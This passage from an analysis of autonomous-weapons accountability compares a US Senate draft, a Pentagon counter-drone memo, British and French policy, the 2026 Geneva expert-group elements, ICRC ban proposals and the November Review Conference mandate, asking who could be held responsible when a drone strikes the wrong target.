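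The phrase itself would probably change little. Commanders already bear general responsibility for their units, and "commanders and operators" does not identify which of them should answer for a particular strike. The detailed requirements matter more. Systems would have to:

- allow supervision by human operators, with a way to intervene or end the attack
- give those operators adequate monitoring data and fail-safe manual control
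- keep records of target selection data and logic

A drone like those reportedly tested near Bakhmut, which sent no video and accepted no commands after it started searching, would seem to fail the first requirement. A timer that ends the search does not let anybody supervise the drone, though the manufacturer might argue that it is a way to end the attack. The provision could therefore be stricter than Directive 3000.09, which lets senior officials approve a weapon with a human out of the loop. But the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous technologies.

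The requirement to keep records would let investigators in the case of the miners' bus see what the camera recorded and which label the software chose. They might still not learn why a neural network chose that label.

The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which may be its most useful part for assigning blame. For example, a unit in one region might report that its drones nearly attacked a bus, and a month later a commander elsewhere might launch the same model on a busy road. She could not claim that she had no warning if the report had reached her, and the repository's staff would have neglected an identifiable duty if they had failed to pass it on.

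The draft gives the Pentagon's office for operational testing much of the work of checking that weapons meet the rules. The Arms Control Association notes that the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

The bill had not become law by mid-November. *Defense Readout* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, reports that the House passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212, while a vote to begin debate on the Senate version failed. Staff from the two armed services committees were negotiating a compromise. The briefing does not list the responsibility provision among the main unresolved differences, perhaps because it is uncontroversial or because defence contractors care less about it. In early December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported doubts about the bill's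 support for the new command, and the fate of the responsibility provision was still unknown.

If Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027, both versions expire. The provision might then have a better chance if reintroduced, because Democrats won both chambers in November and Reed is in line to chair the committee that drafted it.

### Named owners for delay

The Pentagon can write rules that name a person, a duty and a record. On 28 September 2026, Hegseth signed a memo to get counter-drone systems into service faster. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, every approval step must have a responsible owner and a deadline. Anyone who rejects a request for one of these systems must sign an explanation, and an unanswered request goes to the secretary's front office after 30 days. Lawyers should complete weapon reviews within ten days of receiving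 the information they need.

An official who blocks a weapon must therefore sign an explanation. The memo also tells commander to weigh both the risk of delay and the risk of using the system, which is fair, since people can also die when a defence comes too late. But if only refusals require a signed explanation, a cautious official has more to explain than a careless one. The rule could also require whoever approves a weapon to sign a statement of its known error rates and the conditions in which it has not been tested.

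The table compares the American rules by what an investigator could use.

| Rule | Person | Duty | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Approving officials by post; commanders and operators in general | Precise on testing and approved uses, vague on judgement | Approvals, exemptions, tests and training |
| Targeting doctrine (2026) | The commander of the area | Very broad | Not established, as the text is not public |
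| Senate draft | Commanders and operators in general | To keep attacks open to supervision and intervention | Target selection data and reported incidents |
| Counter-drone memo | An owner for each approval step | To decide by a deadline | Signed reasons for refusals |

### Britain and France

British policy also does not require a person to approve each attack. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, its 2022 policy on military AI, the Ministry of Defence insisted on "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, but accepted that this could mean either live supervision or limits that people set in advance. The phrase is about as flexible as the American one. Britain is better at specifying who is responsible. A 2024 directive, JSP 936, tells defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI. An investigator would therefore know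 whom to question first, although such an officer oversees many systems and may know little about the one that failed.

France rejects fully autonomous lethal weapons in principle. But in 2021 the French defence ministry's ethics committee defined these narrowly as weapons that can change their own operating rules beyond the limits people have set. It accepted other lethal weapons with autonomous functions if commanders fix the limits of each mission and the machine cannot alter them. A drone with fixed software that hunts for tanks inside a marked area might be acceptable to France, even though it is an autonomous weapon by the American definition. The French approach gives an investigator a good starting point, because somebody must have set the limits. As in the American case of the miners' bus, it helps much less when the weapon stayed within those limits and killed the wrong people.

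## What states have agreed in Geneva and whether it would close the gap

The American, British and French policies each bind only one country's forces, and each government can change its own policy. An international agreement could give every army the same duties. The closest states have come is a set of "elements of an instrument", which the UN's Group of Governmental Experts adopted by consensus in September 2026. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) quotes the group's mandate, which was to formulate these elements "without prejudging its nature". States could therefore discuss what the instrument would contain without first deciding whether it would bind them.

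The final report's official adoption date is 4 September, but Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says delegates finished in the early hours of the 5th. They were changing the wording until the end. The group's draft of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), already covers the main subjects of the final report, so it is a good guide to the purpose of each clause. It is less reliable for determining what stayed in the text, because the United States and Russia insisted on cuts in the final week.

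### Which weapons the text covers

The final text covers weapons that *can* identify, select and engage targets without an operator, whatever their designers intended. It appears to leave out weapons that attack only a "specific group of targets" chosen by people. Shortly before adoption, the group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, stated how he understood that phrase, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. He said that a particular formation identified by planners counts as a specific group, but that the text applies if planners give the weapon only a category, such as tanks, and it selects which tanks to attack.

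The American directive leaves this question open. Under the chair's reading, an armed service could not avoid the rules by calling every armoured vehicle in a valley one group. But he stated this reading for the record and it is not part of the text, so a government could dispute it later.

The text does not cover software that only proposes targets to a person, so it would not have applied to the lists in Gaza or the strike on the school in Minab. *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, a summary of a *Washington Post* investigation by the Indian news agency IANS, reports that American and Russian diplomats removed a provision requiring people to review AI-identified targets before an attack. If the provision meant every individual target, it would in effect have banned autonomous weapons, because their users do not see individual targets in advance. It may have been more modest. The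 December draft requires a human to assess the legal obligations, particularly regarding the effects of the weapon's targeting functions, and an officer could do that before the launch.

### What the text forbids

The December draft prohibits the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot comply with the law of war. It also prohibits using one if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as that law requires in the circumstances. Most of this repeats existing law.

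The rule about effects is the most useful for assigning blame, because it concerns what an officer could know at launch. An officer who launches a weapon with no idea how it behaves among civilian traffic has broken the rule, even if the weapon hits only tanks. But a crude weapon may satisfy the rule more easily than a sophisticated one. The people who reportedly launched ten drones near Bakhmut could anticipate the effects fairly well, since they expected the drones to attack everything they recognised.

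On 3 September, the chair deleted an earlier paragraph against states making, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. The United Nations transcript *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records his explanation that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken obligations states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Armenia wanted the text to address the risk of weapons being passed on to others.

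According to Human Rights Watch, the final version also removes references to design and development. This is a serious loss if mistakes begin with an engineer's choice of training images, as with the farmers' pipes. The text still covers the people who launch the weapon, but they are often the least able to find such a mistake.

### Knowing what a weapon will do and being able to stop it

The central clause of the text covers human judgement and control. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) lists the clause's four parts as they stood before the final session: a responsible chain of command, limits on each operation, a rule that only people may change the weapon's targets and mission, and a way to deactivate it.

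The limits cover the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks the weapon may make by itself. They should prevent an officer from launching a weapon without knowing what may follow, and they would help an investigator afterwards. Suppose an order allows a drone to attack at most two armoured vehicles within 40 minutes on a six-kilometre stretch of desert road. If it destroys a bus ten kilometres away, the weapon has left its limits, and the engineers have to explain why. If the bus was on that stretch, and a timetable showed that miners travelled there every half hour, the officer has to explain why she chose that road. But the December draft sets no maximum for any of these limits. An army could still permit a nine-hour search over a district with several towns if it decided it could adequately anticipate and control the effects.

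The deactivation clause in the December draft addresses the inability to stop an attack, but a timer would be enough to satisfy it. The clause calls for weapons that people can deactivate in time "and/or" that destroy or disable themselves. A munition that destroys itself after nine hours would therefore comply even if nobody could recall it before then. The commander whose drone hit a water tanker could not have used a timer to save the next tanker. The US Senate's draft is stricter on this point because it requires a way for operators to intervene or end the attack.

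Under the December draft, the system must not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, including through machine learning during the operation. This rule addresses Matthias's worry about machines that keep learning. It keeps the engineers' tests relevant, but it does not address faults present in the software from the start.

The December draft relies on duties before and after a weapon enters service. It asks states to conduct legal reviews of new weapons, repeat the reviews after significant changes to how the weapons select targets, test the weapons in realistic simulations and train the people who use them. It also asks states to reduce automation bias "as much as possible", but doesn't suggest how.

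On 3 September, the chair weakened the duty of states to ensure that people understood the weapon's capabilities. States now had to ensure only that these "can be understood", because, he said, actual understanding is hard to guarantee. This shifts some of the responsibility from the army to the officer. The army has arguably done its part if she receives a clear report on the drone's errors and does not read it, but it has not done its part if it never tested the drone among civilian traffic.

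The July 2026 draft went further and required autonomous weapons to be predictable and reliable. The International Committee of the Red Cross commented on that draft in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), calling such requirements essential for making human control meaningful. The final report dropped both words.

### Records and a person to question

The same paragraph of the July draft required traceability and explainability, which would have helped investigators find out why a weapon selected a target. These words are also missing from the final report. The December draft asks states for effective internal mechanisms to investigate and report possible violations, but an army can have a good investigation office and still lack the data it needs.

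The 1996 mines protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons already requires armies to record where they lay minefields. An equivalent rule for autonomous weapons might cover the launch order, the target profile, the software version and any sensor data the weapon sent back. The US Senate's draft includes a similar requirement, so at least some American legislators think such records are practical.

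The accountability clauses in the December draft start from the principle that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". States, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible for their decisions about these weapons throughout the life cycle. This should stop a general from ending an inquiry by saying that the drone decided for itself. But because the clauses cover only people's decisions, an investigator could not use them to hold anyone responsible if a well-tested drone killed the miners and nobody had decided badly.

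Another clause says that states "must ensure individual accountability", including by operating the weapons within a responsible chain of human command and control. It says states do this in accordance with their existing obligations, which fall well short of requiring that a person answer for every violation, although the quoted words alone seem to require it. An investigator could start with the chain of command but could not learn from it who was responsible for the software's known errors. The British directive is more specific because it requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI.

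The table matches the clauses with the failures they should prevent.

| Failure | Clause in the drafts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knew what the weapon would do | Testing, training, legal reviews, and limits on targets, time, area and number of attacks | No maximum limits, and the final text no longer requires predictability or reliability |
| Nobody could stop it | Timely deactivation or self-destruction | A timer may be enough |
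| No record shows why it attacked | Traceability and explainability, in July 2026 only | Missing from the final text |
| No superior can be identified | A responsible chain of human command and control | No named person for each weapon or duty |

### A text that binds nobody

Türkiye accepted the report on the understanding that it creates no legal obligations. According to the United Nations transcript, its representative said that the references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards" beyond the existing law of war. Türkiye reads "must" in the text as describing duties that a state already has, which differ between states. Türkiye has not joined Additional Protocol I, for instance, so it does not accept that protocol's rule on reviewing new weapons. It also denied that the text requires constant direct control during every phase of an operation.

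Türkiye is right about the clauses' legal status, though other governments may read some of them more generously. France and Portugal, which were happier with the Geneva text, also pointed out that it was not a treaty. If an army ignored the text's limits on time and area, the victims' government could not claim compensation for that alone. It would have to show a breach of the ordinary rules on distinction, proportionality or precautions.

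The elements could have an effect through national rules. If an army copied the limits into its standing orders, an officer who launched a drone without setting them could face a dereliction charge. This depends on each army's willingness, which is also the weakness of the American directive.

### The bans that the Red Cross wants

The ICRC supported the July draft as a basis for negotiations but argued that states need rules beyond existing law. It wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot adequately predict or control, and those that target people. In a working paper, it proposes defining the second kind as weapons triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, or whose target profile represents a person. The wording closely follows the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine.

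The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not seriously endanger civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire them. Even in a trench that contains only enemy soldiers, one may raise his hands to surrender, and the officer who launched the weapon cannot know whether its software will recognise this.

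The ICRC would limit the objects that autonomous weapons may target to those that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A tank remains a military object, but a civilian bus carrying troops at launch may be carrying schoolchildren by the time the weapon finds it. The December draft restricted use to "military objects", and the ICRC complains that this restriction had disappeared by July.

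These proposals would make violations easier to prove. Under the adopted approach, a claimant has to prove what a commander could have foreseen, which requires test results that the commander's army may keep secret. Under the ICRC's rule, the claimant would only have to show that the weapon's target profile described a person. This would help most with claims against states, because a criminal court would also need an offence in national or international law, and the ICRC's two proposed clauses do not create one.

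### When the link is lost

In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) argues that the text fails in exactly the conditions that encourage armies to use autonomy. He says it covers human control before and during deployment, but once a drone is jammed, people can be liable only for what they did before the launch. They never saw the target, because the software had learned what a category of target looks like and then found an example by itself. If the drone kills someone unforeseeably while nobody is watching, he thinks the commander is unlikely to be prosecuted.

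He is right about the prosecution, given the intent that the Rome Statute requires. But people set the limits on area, time and targets before the launch, and an officer who expects jamming has more reason to set them tightly. Losing the link does not excuse a careless launch. In Zaporizhzhia, his example, the operators had reportedly chosen a civilian fuel station before the drone flew.

The lost link does more damage to the evidence. If nobody can verify what a drone saw, investigators can't distinguish an officer who set reasonable limits from one whose drone ignored them. Matthew Miller proposes making commanders decide beforehand whether a weapon continues without contact. A rule could require that and also make them record their reasons. An army facing heavy jamming would probably let its weapons continue, but investigators would then know who had accepted the risk.

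Castellanos-Jankiewicz also objects that the text assigns no responsibility to the companies that build these systems. The December draft does tell states to prevent and suppress violations by persons under their jurisdiction, which could include a company's staff. But it creates no liability for defective products, and a drone's victims are often in a different country from its manufacturer.

### The Review Conference

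The expert group recommended that the Convention's members endorse the elements and decide by consensus how to continue. The members met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 for a conference held every five years. Supporters of a treaty wanted a mandate to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and some wanted it within a year.

In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Magnus Løvold, who supports a treaty, reports that a clear majority backed the 2028 proposal early in the week, but that the mandate then shrank. By Thursday evening, delegates had put the proposal's main terms in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday the "protocol" became a "framework protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts. At about two on Saturday morning, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions".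 Russia reportedly objected to both expressions, and by half past three they had been removed. The final mandate is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

The change of verb may matter less than it seems. In 2019 the General Assembly told a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the result was a treaty. But that mandate specified a convention, while the Geneva mandate leaves the form of the instrument open. Anews, a Turkish news outlet, reports that a group of governmental experts has two years to develop the instrument and can recommend that it become a binding protocol. Every member would then have to agree.

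Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that a binding agreement remained possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Both reactions are reasonable, because the conference continued the work but left in place the veto that had weakened the text in September.

### Why governments disagree

Russia argued at a preparatory meeting in September that the law of war already applies fully to these weapons and that nobody had given convincing reasons for new restrictions. According to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, it also said that the weapons could reduce harm and that each state should decide how to keep them under human control. The last point is the hardest to reconcile with accountability, because an army under investigation could say that it met the standard of control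 it had set for itself.

The United States also holds that existing law is enough, according to a Reuters story published by bdnews24 (2026) in March. In October it proposed spending five years on a non-binding instrument, according to *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*, the Mexican newspaper Excélsior's version of an AFP report. It seems to distrust international regulation of military AI more generally. In 2025 it voted against a broader resolution on the subject, warning of an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The Ukrainian news site RBC-Ukraine reports that diplomats told *The Guardian* the American delegation sought a compromise in November while the Russians deliberately stalled.

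Austria answers that states interpret existing law in many different ways, which could undermine it, and that another round of discussion would not resolve the remaining disputes. In den Bosch told Reuters in March that technology might overtake states if they waited. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch rejected the American timetable because governments can conclude a treaty in 15 months. These are good arguments for starting soon, though a quick treaty could leave out the states that use the weapons most.

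Several governments fall between these positions. Britain stressed keeping the consensus and involving legal, military and technical experts. China says it supports a binding instrument "when conditions have matured", which Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations considers calculated ambiguity. According to RBC-Ukraine, Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye preferred a non-binding agreement, while China, Iran and Ukraine were among the states that supported, or were ready to support, a new protocol.

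Counts of state support vary with what is being counted. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations, 70 of them among the Convention's 128 members. About 100 countries backed binding rules in November, according to Business Standard's *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. On 29 October, 163 states in the General Assembly's disarmament committee, the First Committee, voted for a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it, and nine states abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia.

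The 163 governments that voted in favour made up 92 per cent of those voting or abstaining, but this does not show that they all want a treaty. An instrument can be non-binding, and a General Assembly resolution is easy to support because it commits nobody to anything. Still, the vote suggests that support for new rules extends beyond campaigners.

### A treaty without the major powers

Some observers and former military officials now think states should consider negotiating outside the Convention. Supporters of bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions did this in 1997 and 2008 and produced treaties without the United States or Russia.

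A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could contain rules the Geneva text lacks, such as a duty to keep records and the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people. It could also require criminal penalties, as the 1997 mine treaty does for prohibited activities by people, or on territory, under a member's control. A member state would then have to punish an officer who launched a forbidden weapon, and perhaps a company director who sold one, even without proof of a war crime.

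The treaty would bind only the states that joined it. If Russia stayed out, the family of someone killed by a Russian drone would gain little, and a government that expects to fight Russia might hesitate to give up weapons that Russia keeps. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty banning anti-personnel mines for similar reasons in December 2025, and Finland followed in January 2026.
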